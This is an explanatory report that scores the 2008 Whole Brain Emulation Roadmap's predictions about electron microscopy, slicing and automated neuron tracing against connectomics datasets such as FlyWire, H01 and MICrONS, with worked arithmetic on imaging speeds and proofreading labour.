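# The 2008 Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap's scanning forecasts, scored against connectomics up to 2026

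## What the roadmap predicted about brain scanning, and how to score it

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software. A machine would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, and programmers would use the scan to build a model that reproduces the brain's internal workings closely enough to behave like it. Nobody has done this for a mammal. The best-known plan is *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The roadmap covers microscopes, image software, neuron models and computers, and many of its statements about scanning are specific enough to check against the brain maps that neuroscientists have made since.

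The roadmap began as a white paper for a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. According to the Oxford Martin School's official event page, *Workshop* (2007), the institute invited specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing to identify the problems and milestones between the technology of the day and an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom then worked the participants' suggestions into the paper. Two participants had invented instruments that appear in the forecasts. Kenneth Hayworth invented a machine that slices brain tissue onto tape, and Bruce McCormick invented a microscope that images tissue while a knife cuts it. The forecasts therefore drew on engineering knowledge, but they may also reflect some optimism from the inventors.

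The authors also wanted the plan to be open to refutation, and took their standard from *Falsifiable design*, an essay by the computer scientist Nick Szabo (2007). Szabo had complained that talk about technologies nobody can yet build swings between dismissal and hype. He proposed a looser version of the rule that a patent must describe an invention well enough for another engineer to build it. The designer of a theoretical technology need only describe a series of experiments that would lead to a working device if they succeeded, and would show that the design probably cannot work if they failed. The designer also owes readers "a map of the uncertainties and edge cases in the design". Szabo did not ask for dates, which may be part of the reason the roadmap puts so few on scanning.

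### Which capability matures last

Sandberg and Bostrom divided whole brain emulation into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan (turning images into an inventory of cells, connections and their properties), and simulating the result on a computer. They thought these three capabilities were unlikely to mature at the same time, and argued that the order in which they matured would decide how much warning the rest of the world got.

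If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers can emulate small animals first and larger ones as computers improve, so everybody sees human emulation coming. If interpretation comes last, fast microscopes and big computers will already be available when somebody solves it. A fairly small project could then move from simple to complex organisms in a short time, and society might have little chance to think about human emulation before it arrives.

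Scanning can fall on either side of this divide. If microscopes lack the resolution, someone has to invent a better method, and a sudden breakthrough is possible. If the resolution is good enough but the microscopes are too slow, the remedy is to buy more of them. The pace then depends on how much governments or companies choose to spend, which also gives them more control over whether it happens at all. Sandberg and Bostrom base this on what they call funding elasticity, the idea that money can scale up a facility fairly easily but produces understanding much less reliably.

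The argument is only partly right to treat interpretation as a problem of insight, because people can correct the mistakes of tracing software by hand, and a project with enough money can hire more people. Much like slow scanning, an interpretation bottleneck of this kind would be expensive and visible, and more investment would ease it. The surprise would still be possible, since better software could remove most of the labour in a short time. Which of the two situations holds therefore depends on why tracing is slow, as well as whether it is.

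In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) divide the work differently, into three core capabilities. These are recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and emulation with a body. Scanning and interpretation both fall under mapping structure, while recording the living brain is a separate task. They expect recording to lag in large brains even as structural maps of those brains become feasible. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom left open whether researchers could read a neuron's function off its anatomy. If they cannot, good scans alone will not cause the surprise or the spending race.

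### What a scan has to capture

A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them along a fibre called an axon. Neurons signal to one another at junctions called synapses. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses between them.

The word "connectome" has not always been used this strictly. Sporns, Tononi and Kötter (2005) proposed it in *The Human Connectome* for the wiring of the human brain at the scale of single neurons, small groups of neurons, or whole brain regions. They considered the single-neuron version unrealistic for the near future and recommended starting with regions. The roadmap's glossary follows them in allowing connections "between regions or neurons", which makes one of the claims below ambiguous.

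Making a neuron-level connectome destroys the brain. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe the usual procedure, technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, slice it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and follows each cell from one section to the next, and people then correct its errors.

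Electron microscopes are necessary because the thinnest parts of neurons are too small for an ordinary light microscope, which blurs anything below roughly 200 nanometres. Many synapses sit on spines, small knobs joined to the dendrite by a narrow neck. These necks and the finest axons measure about 50 nanometres across or less. Missing a neck in the tracing disconnects a synapse from its neuron. A break in a traced axon is worse because it disconnects every synapse beyond it.

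The workshop's participants therefore settled on voxels, or three-dimensional image points, of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Each slice would be 50 nanometres thick and imaged at 5-nanometre resolution across its face. A 50-nanometre axon would span about ten voxels across the face, but one running parallel to the cut might appear in only one slice. Sandberg and Bostrom got this specification from an informal poll. Most participants thought an emulation would need the wiring plus the electrical and perhaps the chemical state of each cell. Two thought coarser models might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would have to include the states of protein complexes, which voxels of this size can't show. The specification is a reasonable working assumption for mapping connections, but it is little evidence of whether connections are enough for an emulation.

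At that resolution one cubic millimetre of tissue contains 800 trillion voxels. The brains of interest differ enormously in size:

- An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons.
- A mouse has about 70 million, 500 times as many, in a brain of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. That is roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁷ voxels.
- A human has about 86 billion, some 1,200 times as many as the mouse. Sandberg and Bostrom put the whole human brain at 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels.

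No one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at this level. Wellcome, a British research funder, treats it as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years in its plan *Scaling up connectomics*. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2025), Collins, Huffman and Koene, two of whom took part in the workshop, judge that mouse connectomes could soon be feasible and that human ones remain a distant goal.

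### The claims

The table gives the roadmap's checkable statements about scanning and tracing, with the page on which each appears.

| Claim | Wording | Page | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| An electron microscope with 1,000 beams | "reachable within the next ten years" | 51 | Dated forecast |
| A detailed connectome, including cortical minicolumns | possible "in the very near future" | 54 | Undated expectation |
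| Image interpretation may slow early work, but not for good | "this bottleneck is unlikely to remain" | 63 | Undated expectation |
| Microscopes need only slightly finer resolution | "relatively modest increases in microscopy resolution" | 83 | Undated expectation |
| Researchers can map the anatomy of a small brain | "entirely feasible and useful to neuroscience" | 83 | Undated expectation |
| Funding for automated facilities is a main brake | among the factors "most likely to hold back large-scale simulations" | 83 | Undated expectation |
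| A large fleet of microscopes could image a human brain in under four years | "If 1,000 SEMs each utilizing 1,000 beamlets" | 51 | Conditional calculation |

A dated forecast is late if its deadline passes before it comes true. The 1,000-beam microscope was due by 2018, and each beam had to be as fast as a single beam was in 2008, so a machine with 1,000 slower beams would miss the target. An undated expectation can turn out wrong, but calling it late requires a judgement about what its wording allowed. The last row, where SEM means scanning electron microscope, is a conditional calculation. It includes no date and no prediction that the machines would be built, so the fact that nobody has built 1,000 of them does not count against it, though its inputs or arithmetic may be faulty.

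Sandberg and Bostrom expected the interpretation bottleneck to fade because computers would get cheaper. They were considering processing time and did not mention human labour. They were more confident about resolution in the scanning chapter than in the discussion. In the scanning chapter, they wrote that microscopes appeared to have already reached the required resolution, provided that wiring and cell electrophysiology were enough for emulation.

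The roadmap's claims about bottlenecks are the hardest to score because it names several. One passage calls imaging time "a major barrier", another calls data handling "at present a bottleneck", and a third places the difficulty more in interpreting images than in obtaining them. The closing discussion names computing power and funding. With that many candidates, at least one was likely to look prescient. It is fair to score the roadmap only on its closing statement, which gives the authors' overall judgement, and to give it no credit for the others.

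The roadmap gives no price for scanning, either in its chapters on scanning and image processing or in its discussion. The closest it comes is a footnote remark that "initial scans are likely to be expensive". Sandberg and Bostrom give dollar figures only for computers and storage. Present cost estimates for a whole mouse brain can therefore show whether money has become the obstacle they expected, but can't be compared with a 2008 price.

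### The verdicts

Each claim gets one of five verdicts:

- *Met on time*: the result existed by the stated date or, for an undated claim, within the time its wording fairly allows.
- *Met late*: the result exists, but arrived after that.
- *Not met*: nobody had produced the result by late 2026.
- *Met by another route*: researchers reached the goal with a different technique from the one in the roadmap.
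- *Too vague to score*: fair readings give different verdicts, and the text offers no good reason to prefer one.

Cautiously worded claims, such as "appears reachable", still count as forecasts, since otherwise no outcome could be evidence against them. But a claim that something is feasible is easier to confirm than to refute, because one success proves it right, while a long delay may only mean that nobody paid for the attempt.

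The score for the minicolumn claim depends heavily on how the claim is read. A minicolumn is a thin vertical thread of cells running through the cortex, the brain's outer sheet. Sporns and colleagues estimate that it contains 80 to 100 neurons and is 30 to 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that Hayworth's tape slicer or McCormick's knife-edge microscope should let researchers map the brain's wiring in detail in "the very near future", and singled out "the exact interconnections of cortical minicolumns". They gave no year, but they allowed ten years for the 1,000-beam microscope in the same chapter, so "the very near future" can hardly mean later than 2018.

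On a narrow reading, the claim concerns the wiring in and around minicolumns in a sample of cortex. A cubic millimetre of cortex has room for roughly 400 to 1,100 columns of that width. In 2021, the MICrONS project released a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and the H01 map of a similar volume of human cortex also came out. On this reading the claim came true late, and even that is a generous score because the claim includes the word "exact" and both maps still contained many tracing errors.

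Read broadly, the claim concerns the connections among minicolumns across an entire brain. In 2005 Sporns and colleagues estimated that such a map of the human brain might have 10 to 100 million elements, and thought it was not yet possible to trace every minicolumn in one individual. Roe (2019) wrote in *Columnar connectome* that the primate brain still lacked a map at this scale. On this reading, the claim was not met. A third reading takes "should be possible" to mean only that the instruments would be good enough if somebody paid for the work, which is too vague to score.

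The roadmap offers McCormick's microscope and Hayworth's slicer as alternatives for the same job, but they suit different kinds of map. McCormick's microscope used light and resolved about 300 nanometres, six times the width of a spine neck. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, a 2012 paper, states that only electron microscopy can confirm a synapse, so his instrument suits a coarse map of columns. Hayworth's slicer fed an electron microscope and suits a map of every synapse. The minicolumn is also not well defined. According to the review *The fractal brain*, minicolumns vary a good deal in size and composition, and recent evidence challenges any direct match between functional columns and anatomical ones.

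The broad reading is still better, because the sentence refers to a connectome "of the brain" and a cubic millimetre of cortex is only part of one. The minicolumn claim therefore counts as "not met", though a charitable reader could at most score it as "met late".

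## Electron microscope speed: forecast and result

The roadmap's forecasts of scanning speed are easy to check because they rest on a few multiplications. The numbers depend on the type of microscope. A scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam across a surface and records one point at a time. A transmission electron microscope sends electrons through a very thin slice and photographs a whole field at once. In serial-section microscopy, technicians cut all the slices before imaging and keep them. In block-face microscopy, the machine images the top of a solid block, removes a thin layer with a knife or an ion beam, and repeats, so each layer can be imaged only before it is removed.

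### The arithmetic of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom used ten cubic millimetres of visual cortex as their test case, which is 8 × 10¹⁵ voxels at 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres each. Block-face microscopes of the time recorded about 100,000 voxels a second, because a solid block can only be stained lightly, and the faint signal takes longer to read. One machine would have needed about 2,500 years, which the roadmap gives as "on the order of 2,000". Loose slices can be stained more heavily, which allowed about a million voxels a second and reduced the time to about 250 years, rounded to 200 in the roadmap.

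The proposed solution was to image less of the block at high resolution. Hayworth's tape slicer, at four minutes a slice, could turn the block into a library of slices in about three months. A researcher would image the whole library coarsely in a few days, pick out a neuron, and then re-image only the places its branches ran through at high resolution. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a circuit of many neurons might need only a thousandth of the volume imaged in fine detail, which would cut the imaging time from 250 years to three months. Block-face machines can't do this because they destroy the layers before anyone knows which ones to re-image.

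For a whole human brain they assumed that a tenth of the volume would need fine imaging, with white matter and the insides of cell bodies done more coarsely:

- Voxels to image finely: 1.1 × 10²¹ ÷ 10 = 1.1 × 10²⁰
- Speed of the fleet: 1,000 microscopes × 1,000 beams × 10⁶ voxels a second = 10¹² voxels a second
- Time: 1.1 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹² = 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.5 years

The arithmetic is correct, but two pages later the roadmap gives the brain 1.4 × 10²¹ voxels, which would take 4.4 years to scan and exceed the forecast of "less than 4 years". That count implies a brain volume of 1,750 cubic centimetres, while the smaller count used in the forecast implies about 1,375. The smaller count is better, since Collins and colleagues use a volume of roughly 1,200. The assumption that only a tenth of the brain needs fine imaging matters far more, because the same fleet of microscopes would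 take 35 years to image the whole brain that finely.

### A thousand beams

Sandberg and Bostrom based their forecast of a 1,000-beam microscope by 2018 on work in the chip industry. Chip makers wanted to draw circuits with electron beams, which can make finer features than ultraviolet light, but a single beam was much too slow for mass production. Several companies and research groups were therefore developing machines with hundreds or thousands of beams. Sandberg and Bostrom expected these machines to be straightforward to turn into microscopes.

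The multi-beam microscopes that brain mappers got have far fewer beams than forecast. *Imaging a 1 mm3 Volume of Rat Cortex Using a MultiBeam SEM* (Schalek, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes a 61-beam machine at Harvard. According to Collins and colleagues, a 91-beam version was on sale by 2025. That was seven years after the forecast's deadline, and 91 beams is 9 per cent of the number forecast.

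Peak speed came closer to the forecast, with the Harvard machine recording 200 million pixels a second against the roadmap's one billion. (Each slice is one voxel thick, so pixels and voxels are the same here.) Schalek and colleagues expected 250 to 300 million after improvements to the moving stage, focusing and beam spacing. Each beam was faster than the forecast required, at about 3.3 million pixels a second, and the fastest single-beam microscope in their comparison reached 11 million. About 300 beams like Harvard's would have matched the forecast speed. If the 91-beam model's beams are no faster than those of 2016, it peaks at around 300 million pixels a second.

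Peak rates leave out the time a microscope spends changing samples, refocusing and standing idle. H01, a sample of human temporal cortex removed during epilepsy surgery, shows what one of these machines achieved over a whole project. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) report cutting the sample into 5,019 slices averaging 33.9 nanometres thick and imaging them at 4 nanometres per pixel with a 61-beam Zeiss microscope. Collins and colleagues give the imaging time as 326 days, close to the "full year" in Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*.

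Working out the average takes one correction. The knife squeezed the tissue by 28 per cent in the direction of the cut, and the published volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres allows for this. The slices that went under the microscope held only about 0.76 cubic millimetres:

- Voxels: 0.76 mm³ ÷ (4 × 4 × 33.9 nm³) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁵
- Average speed: 1.4 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 326 days ≈ 50 million voxels a second

The voxel count is consistent with the size of the finished image set, 1.4 petabytes, at one byte per voxel. The raw images totalled 1.8 petabytes, partly because neighbouring tiles overlap. Counting all the raw data raises the average speed to 64 million voxels per second.

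Fifty million voxels a second is fifty times the 2008 rate for stained slices, but only a quarter of the peak that the Harvard group reported in 2016 and a twentieth of the forecast. For the rat sample, the group had planned to image a cubic millimetre in less than six months. The roadmap's microscope, with its slightly coarser voxels, would have taken nine days.

The 1,000-beam forecast is therefore *not met* on number of beams, peak speed or speed over a real project. The miss also undermines the calculation for the human brain, which assumes that a microscope can sustain its peak speed for years. At H01's pace, 1,000 machines would need about a thousand years to image a human brain, or about a century if imaging a tenth of it were enough.

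### How the images were made

Of the three best-known image sets, only H01 came from a multi-beam microscope. The other two came from transmission microscopes, the type the roadmap considered least likely to scale.

The first was the brain of a female fruit fly, the basis of the later connectome called FlyWire. *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* (Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia imaged it. The team rebuilt two transmission electron microscopes with four fast cameras each, and made a stage that moved to the next field in 30 to 50 milliseconds, compared with about four seconds for a conventional stage. At 50 million pixels a second, imaging a slice through the whole brain took less than seven minutes.

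Changing samples and marking out the area to image took another ten minutes for every three slices, which cut the rate to 27 million pixels a second. One operator ran both microscopes during ordinary working hours, so they sat idle for much of the project. Including nights and weekends, the average over the project's roughly 16 months works out at about 2.5 million pixels a second. A third microscope with a robotic sample changer joined late and imaged 17 per cent of the slices.

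The mouse project, MICrONS, imaged a larger block. *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit*, a study of small blood vessels that uses the MICrONS images, gives the block's dimensions as 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 millimetres, with 40-nanometre slices and pixels of about 4 nanometres. Collins and colleagues describe a run, published by Yin and colleagues in 2020, in which six automated transmission microscopes imaged a cubic millimetre of brain in six months. The tissue was very probably the MICrONS block, since the volume, pixel size and slice thickness all match. The table is based on the assumption that it was.

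| | Fly brain | H01 | MICrONS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopes | Two transmission with four cameras each, later a third with one | One 61-beam scanning | Six automated transmission |
| Slices | 7,062 cut, 7,050 imaged | 5,019 | 20,000 to 33,000, depending on the direction of the cut |
| Slice thickness | About 40 nm | 33.9 nm on average | 40 nm |
| Volume | About 0.08 mm³ | 1.05 mm³ | About 0.93 mm³ |
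| Imaging time | About 16 months | 326 days | About 6 months |
| Data | 106 terabytes | 1.8 petabytes raw, 1.4 aligned | Over a petabyte |
| Average voxels a second | About 2.5 million | About 50 million | About 100 million |

The fly volume is Zheng and colleagues' estimate. Collins and colleagues give 0.0175 cubic millimetres, so comparisons with the fly per cubic millimetre are unreliable. The averages in the last row don't depend on the volume, because they come from voxel counts.

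Six second-hand transmission microscopes, bought and modified for about $1.5 million in total, were together twice as fast as a multi-beam machine that cost about $4 million. Each of the six imaged 16 or 17 million voxels a second, slower than the multi-beam machine, but they were cheap enough to run side by side.

A group at Princeton has since modified the same model of microscope so that the electron beam covers nine neighbouring fields before the stage moves. Collins and colleagues report the group's estimate that four of these microscopes, running 65 per cent of the time, could image a cubic millimetre in 37 days. Each would average about 130 million voxels a second, nearly three times H01's average and an eighth of what the roadmap expected from one machine. The estimate is a projection from measured speeds, and a long project can lose a lot of time, as H01 did.

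### The choice of method

Sandberg and Bostrom doubted transmission microscopy because of how its slices had to be handled. Electrons have to pass through the sample, so each slice sits on a fragile film across a slot in a small metal grid, and technicians lifted it there by hand with an eyelash. The roadmap ruled out handling slices by hand for a volume of ten cubic millimetres. It also noted that a camera records many pixels at once and could in principle be orders of magnitude faster than a scanning beam, though in practice the advantage was slight in 2008.

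The fly team, Zheng and colleagues, used the slot grids anyway, with three slices on each. Two films ruptured in storage, destroying six slices, and others broke under the beam, mostly after imaging. But the team lost only 12 of 7,062 slices before full imaging. Fragility was a minor problem at this scale, and the speed advantage was real once cameras and stages improved.

A fly brain is still much smaller than ten cubic millimetres. For larger samples, the roadmap itself suggested that a machine like Hayworth's might collect slices on tape with ready-made slots, so that transmission microscopes could image them. The first tape-collecting machines used tape that blocks electrons, so their slices could be imaged only with scanning microscopes. A later system, GridTape, made transmission microscopy possible by using tape that lets electrons through. *FAST-EM array tomography* credits the combination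 of automatic tape collection and faster microscopes, both transmission and multi-beam, with making millimetre-sized samples possible.

Slicing has not sped up much. GridTape can prepare about 0.16 cubic millimetres a day, according to figures from Collins and colleagues, while Hayworth's prototype managed about 0.11 in short runs. The roadmap's plan for a human brain needed 1,000 slicers working at ten times the prototype's speed. Collins and colleagues nevertheless think imaging is still the slower step, because wider knives could cut larger slices.

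The roadmap correctly predicted that tape would make larger samples possible, and H01 used almost exactly the method it preferred, tape with a scanning microscope. It was wrong about transmission microscopes, which produced the fly images and very probably the MICrONS ones too. The forecast about the choice of method is most fairly scored as *met by another route*.

Block-face imaging did better than the roadmap suggests, though on small brains. Hayworth supplied the roadmap's text on ion-beam microscopes, which compared them unfavourably with his own slicer. Twelve years later he co-authored *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020), which presented Janelia's ion-beam map of the central part of the fly brain. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) lists block-face imaging and transmission microscopy as the two methods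 used to produce the fly connectomes.

This is consistent with the roadmap's arithmetic, which concerned ten cubic millimetres. Even at the 2008 rate, one block-face machine could have imaged 0.08 cubic millimetres in about 20 years, and a few faster machines can share that work. Wide blocks remain a problem because the ion beam loses energy as it travels along the surface and cuts unevenly. Collins and colleagues describe a newer design that points a gentler beam straight down and could shave blocks of any width. Another technique combines the two approaches by cutting thick slices, which are easier to handle, and then shaving each one with ions between images.

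McCormick's knife-edge microscope contributed to none of these image sets. It had the highest listed speed of any instrument in the roadmap, already reading 200 million pixels a second in 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that it could scan a mouse brain in a hundred hours. But its resolution was too low to show synapses.

The claim that microscopes would need only modest gains in resolution is *met on time*, though only for wiring. Hayworth's slicer already allowed voxels of 5 × 5 × 40 nanometres in 2008, and the fly team's were 4 × 4 × 40. The requirement may have been too strict. Collins and colleagues consider voxels of up to 13 × 13 × 46 nanometres potentially good enough for tracing if the staining and contrast are good. Voxels of that size have six times the volume of the roadmap's, so a scan would produce a sixth of the data.

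### The trial in visual cortex

The ten cubic millimetres were meant for an experiment on the circuit that makes some cells in the primary visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Neuroscientists still disagreed about that circuit in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed recording such cells in a cat or a primate and then tracing several dozen of them in the same tissue. Researchers would also trace dozens of incoming fibres back to their source in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and try to reproduce the cells' responses in a model. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this was "potentially feasible in the near-term" with selective imaging.

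MICrONS did the hardest part of this in a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how the project recorded neurons' activity in the living animal and then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes. The tissue contains about 120,000 neurons, far more than the trial called for. But it has less than a tenth of the proposed volume and contains only cortex, so the fibres from the thalamus end at its edge and nobody can trace them to their source.

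Two American projects now aim for ten cubic millimetres. One, led by Harvard, is mapping the mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The other, led by the Allen Institute, traces the loop that connects the cortex, the basal ganglia and the thalamus. Zanichelli and colleagues report that changed priorities at the US National Institutes of Health seem to have affected the Harvard project in early 2025, although the technical work appears to be continuing. One of the projects plans to run two 91-beam microscopes for five years, a rate of one cubic millimetre per machine per year, which is slightly slower than H01.

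The trial as proposed is *not met*, and its shortcut, selective imaging, was not widely adopted either. The teams behind the fly and H01 images photographed everything at full resolution because they wanted every connection in the tissue, which left little to skip. Selective imaging reduces the work a thousandfold only for someone who wants a few neurons and can ignore the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues still list "intelligent imaging strategies" among what needs to improve before the field can scale to mammalian brains.

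The minicolumn claim is still *not met* after these image sets, because it concerns a whole brain. H01 spans all six layers of the cortex, so it can contain minicolumns at their full height, but the slab is only 170 micrometres thick and about 2 millimetres wide, which leaves room for a few hundred of them at most.

### Clow's objection

Some early readers thought even the fly result was too much to expect. In 2010 *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap* called scanning "really, really hard (to the point of impossibility in my mind)". The piece was a set of quick notes published as a guest post on a blog. Clow argued that the obstacle was slicing the brain, not microscope resolution. Sufficiently sharp microscopes can image only an exposed surface, so someone must cut the brain thin enough to expose every synapse, and the blade smashes whatever is in its path. He expected slicing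 to destroy at least half of the tissue. He made an exception for tiny worms, which are only a few neurons thick.

Clow was wrong about slicing by a wide margin. Zheng and colleagues sliced a fly brain about 250 micrometres deep and lost 0.2 per cent of the slices. The two largest gaps were each three slices wide, or about 120 nanometres. The team also lost about 3 per cent of the camera images to damage and other faults, but could still follow fine branches from one slice to the next. In H01, the knife squeezed the tissue, but the researchers could correct for that.

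Clow has a better case on scale, where he wrote that "you just can't scan enough of a brain" with microscopes of this kind. That is still true of human brains, since H01 is about a millionth of one. Jeff Lichtman, one of the project's leaders, told Popular Science that a complete human connectome was "a bridge too far" with current technology. But Lichtman's obstacle is the number of microscope-years, which more and faster machines can reduce, whereas Clow had argued that the tissue would not survive the process at all.

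Clow was much less worried about the steps after scanning. He skipped most of the roadmap's material on computing, guessed that faster computers would meet the computing needs, and said that interpreting the images didn't seem like the really hard part.

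## Automatic tracing of neurons: forecast and result

In 2008 people still interpreted brain images mostly by hand, outlining every cell membrane in one slice after another. Sandberg and Bostrom put the time required at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A cubic millimetre contains a billion cubic micrometres, so tracing it would take 1 to 2 billion hours, or 500,000 to 1 million working years of 2,000 hours each.

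*SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* reports that outlining took 200 to 400 hours per millimetre of nerve fibre, and that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains at least 4 kilometres of axon and about 1 kilometre of dendrite. For those 5 kilometres, this separate estimate also comes to 1 to 2 billion hours. Later tracers were faster, but not by enough to matter. DeFelipe, in *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”*, cites a project whose experienced tracers needed about 15 minutes per cubic micrometre, or 250 million hours for a cubic millimetre.

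Sandberg and Bostrom expected software to take over the tracing of neurons. They wrote that basic contouring algorithms, which find the outlines of cells, "appear to work reasonably well", and thought it likely that someone could build a synapse detector. Many of the tracing programs they surveyed used light-microscope images and treated dendrites as plain cylinders, although dendrites often have spines. They knew about this weakness and mentioned that programs trained on real examples worked better, but they still expected better hardware to remove the bottleneck in interpreting images.

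### From images to neurons

Tracing now starts with alignment, because slices stretch, crack and fold. For H01, software compared small patches of neighbouring slices, worked out how far each patch had shifted, and warped one slice to fit the other. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS team trained neural networks to do the same job. Large folds were still the main cause of tracing errors.

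The next step is segmentation, the automatic division of the images into separate cells. Neural networks learn to do this from examples that people have labelled. For MICrONS, a network estimated how likely neighbouring voxels were to belong to the same cell, and a program then joined fragments if the average likelihood along their shared border was high. The H01 team used a flood-filling network, which starts from a point inside one cell and spreads outward until the cell is filled, then starts again in the next. To test whether two fragments belong together, the software runs the network from a point in each and joins them if the results match.

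Other networks find the synapses and identify the sending and receiving cells. The MICrONS software detected 524 million synapses. Bae and colleagues compared a sample with 8,611 synapses that people had marked, and found that 96 per cent of the detections were real and that the software had detected 89 per cent of the synapses present. Shapson-Coe and colleagues report that H01's detector missed 11 per cent of excitatory synapses and 35 per cent of inhibitory ones.

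Proofreading, the last step, corrects false splits, which cut one neuron into pieces, and false merges, which join parts of different cells. Software that joins fragments more readily makes fewer splits but more merges, so no setting avoids both. Shapson-Coe and colleagues measured this trade-off on 104 cells. A segmentation that joined fragments readily needed 400 merge corrections and 238 split corrections per cell, while a more cautious one needed 257 and 504. They chose the cautious version, although it needed more corrections in total.

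Splits are preferable to false merges because false merges create connections that don't exist. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* describes a search of the MICrONS data for pairs of excitatory neurons joined by four or more synapses. The unproofread data contained over 10,000 such pairs, and about 97 per cent of them were merge errors. False merges can be rare in a well-segmented volume. For *The songbird basal ganglia connectome*, an expert checked 500 neurons of one type and found false merges in only six, but the long axons that leave the region were still fragmented.

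### Why mouse neurons are harder

A mistake rate that hardly matters in a fly can ruin a map of a mouse brain, because mouse axons are so much longer. Suppose that software makes one mistake, at random, per 5 millimetres of fibre. The chance that a neuron has none is then e raised to the power of minus its length divided by 5 millimetres:

- The median neuron lying wholly within the fly brain has 0.685 millimetres of fibre. It has 0.14 mistakes on average and an 87 per cent chance of having none.
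- The longest excitatory axon in the MICrONS paper measures 18.9 millimetres. It would have 3.8 mistakes on average and a 2 per cent chance of having none.

For the mouse axon to have the same 87 per cent chance, the software would have to make about 28 times fewer mistakes, or one every 14 centimetres. The real situation is worse than the example suggests, because a single break near the cell body loses everything beyond it and a single false merge spoils two cells. In MICrONS, the segmentation initially merged 17,753 neurons into 7,050 objects.

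### Hours per neuron

FlyWire has the best record of how much labour a finished map takes. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) report 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. The map took 3,013,513 edits at an average of 79 seconds each, which comes to about 66,000 hours, or 33 person-years, and just under half an hour per neuron. The 79-second average is rough because it comes from timing early tasks and adjusting for simpler later ones.

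Paid workers did most of the proofreading, with help from volunteers. The paid workers included university staff in Princeton and Cambridge and employees of two companies, one in the Philippines and one in Switzerland. The project also invited the top 100 players of Eyewire, an online game in which people trace neurons. These players wrote a guide to cell types and built extra tools for the editing software. Hundreds of scientists and proofreaders from more than 50 laboratories took part, and many of the scientists corrected the neurons they wanted to study.

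The result is accurate but incomplete. When experts proofread 826 of the neurons again, the earlier versions scored 99.2 per cent by volume on a measure that combines missing and wrongly added parts. But the team concentrated on the thick backbones of neurons and left many fine twigs unattached. Only 44.7 per cent of the receiving sides of synapses are attached to a proofread neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that reaching 50 per cent would require checking over 700,000 more fragments. The map includes nearly all connections of ten or more synapses, but weaker ones may be missing.

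Janelia's earlier map of the central fly brain took 50 person-years for about 20,000 largely complete neurons, or five hours per neuron. FlyWire looks ten times as efficient, but the true gain is smaller because the Janelia team also worked on neurons cut off at the edge of its sample.

A newer map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord contains 166,000 neurons, according to *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026). *Autoproof* (2025), which tested correction software on the male fly, cites an estimate of 50 to 100 person-years for proofreading a large connectome. If proofreading the male fly's map took that long, each neuron needed 36 to 72 minutes of work, so there is no sign that labour per neuron fell after FlyWire. However, the *Autoproof* software attached about 200,000 fragments automatically, which saved an estimated four person-years.

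Nobody has proofread a cubic millimetre of mammalian cortex in full. Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021) announced H01 with 104 proofread cells. The sample has about 57,000 cells, at most a third of them neurons, so well under 1 per cent of the cells had been proofread. The cautious segmentation needed 761 corrections per cell. At FlyWire's rate of 79 seconds per correction, one cell would take nearly 17 hours, though the two teams used different tools and may have counted corrections differently.

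The larger part of MICrONS has 84,035 individually segmented neurons, and 1,433 of them have proofread axons, some much more complete than others. An axon needs 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon edits a week, so one axon takes about 7 to 100 hours, assuming a 40-hour week. Dendrites need much less work, since 99 per cent of the inputs that the software assigned to a neuron were correct before proofreading.

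| Map | Neurons | Proofread | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire, 2024 | 139,255 | All | About 29 minutes per neuron |
| Male fly, 2026 | 166,000 | Not comparable | 36 to 72 minutes per neuron, if the general estimate applies |
| H01 | At most 19,000 | 104 at release | About 17 hours per neuron, at FlyWire's speed |
| MICrONS | 84,035 | 1,433 axons, to varying extents | 7 to 100 hours per axon |

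### Replacing the proofreaders

Google's PATHFINDER is designed to trace long axons. It divides the images into fragments, proposes ways to join them, and scores how plausible each resulting shape is for a neuron. In a test on all the axons in a sample of mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method. Its developers estimate that proofreading a whole mouse brain could be up to 84 times faster than previously estimated.

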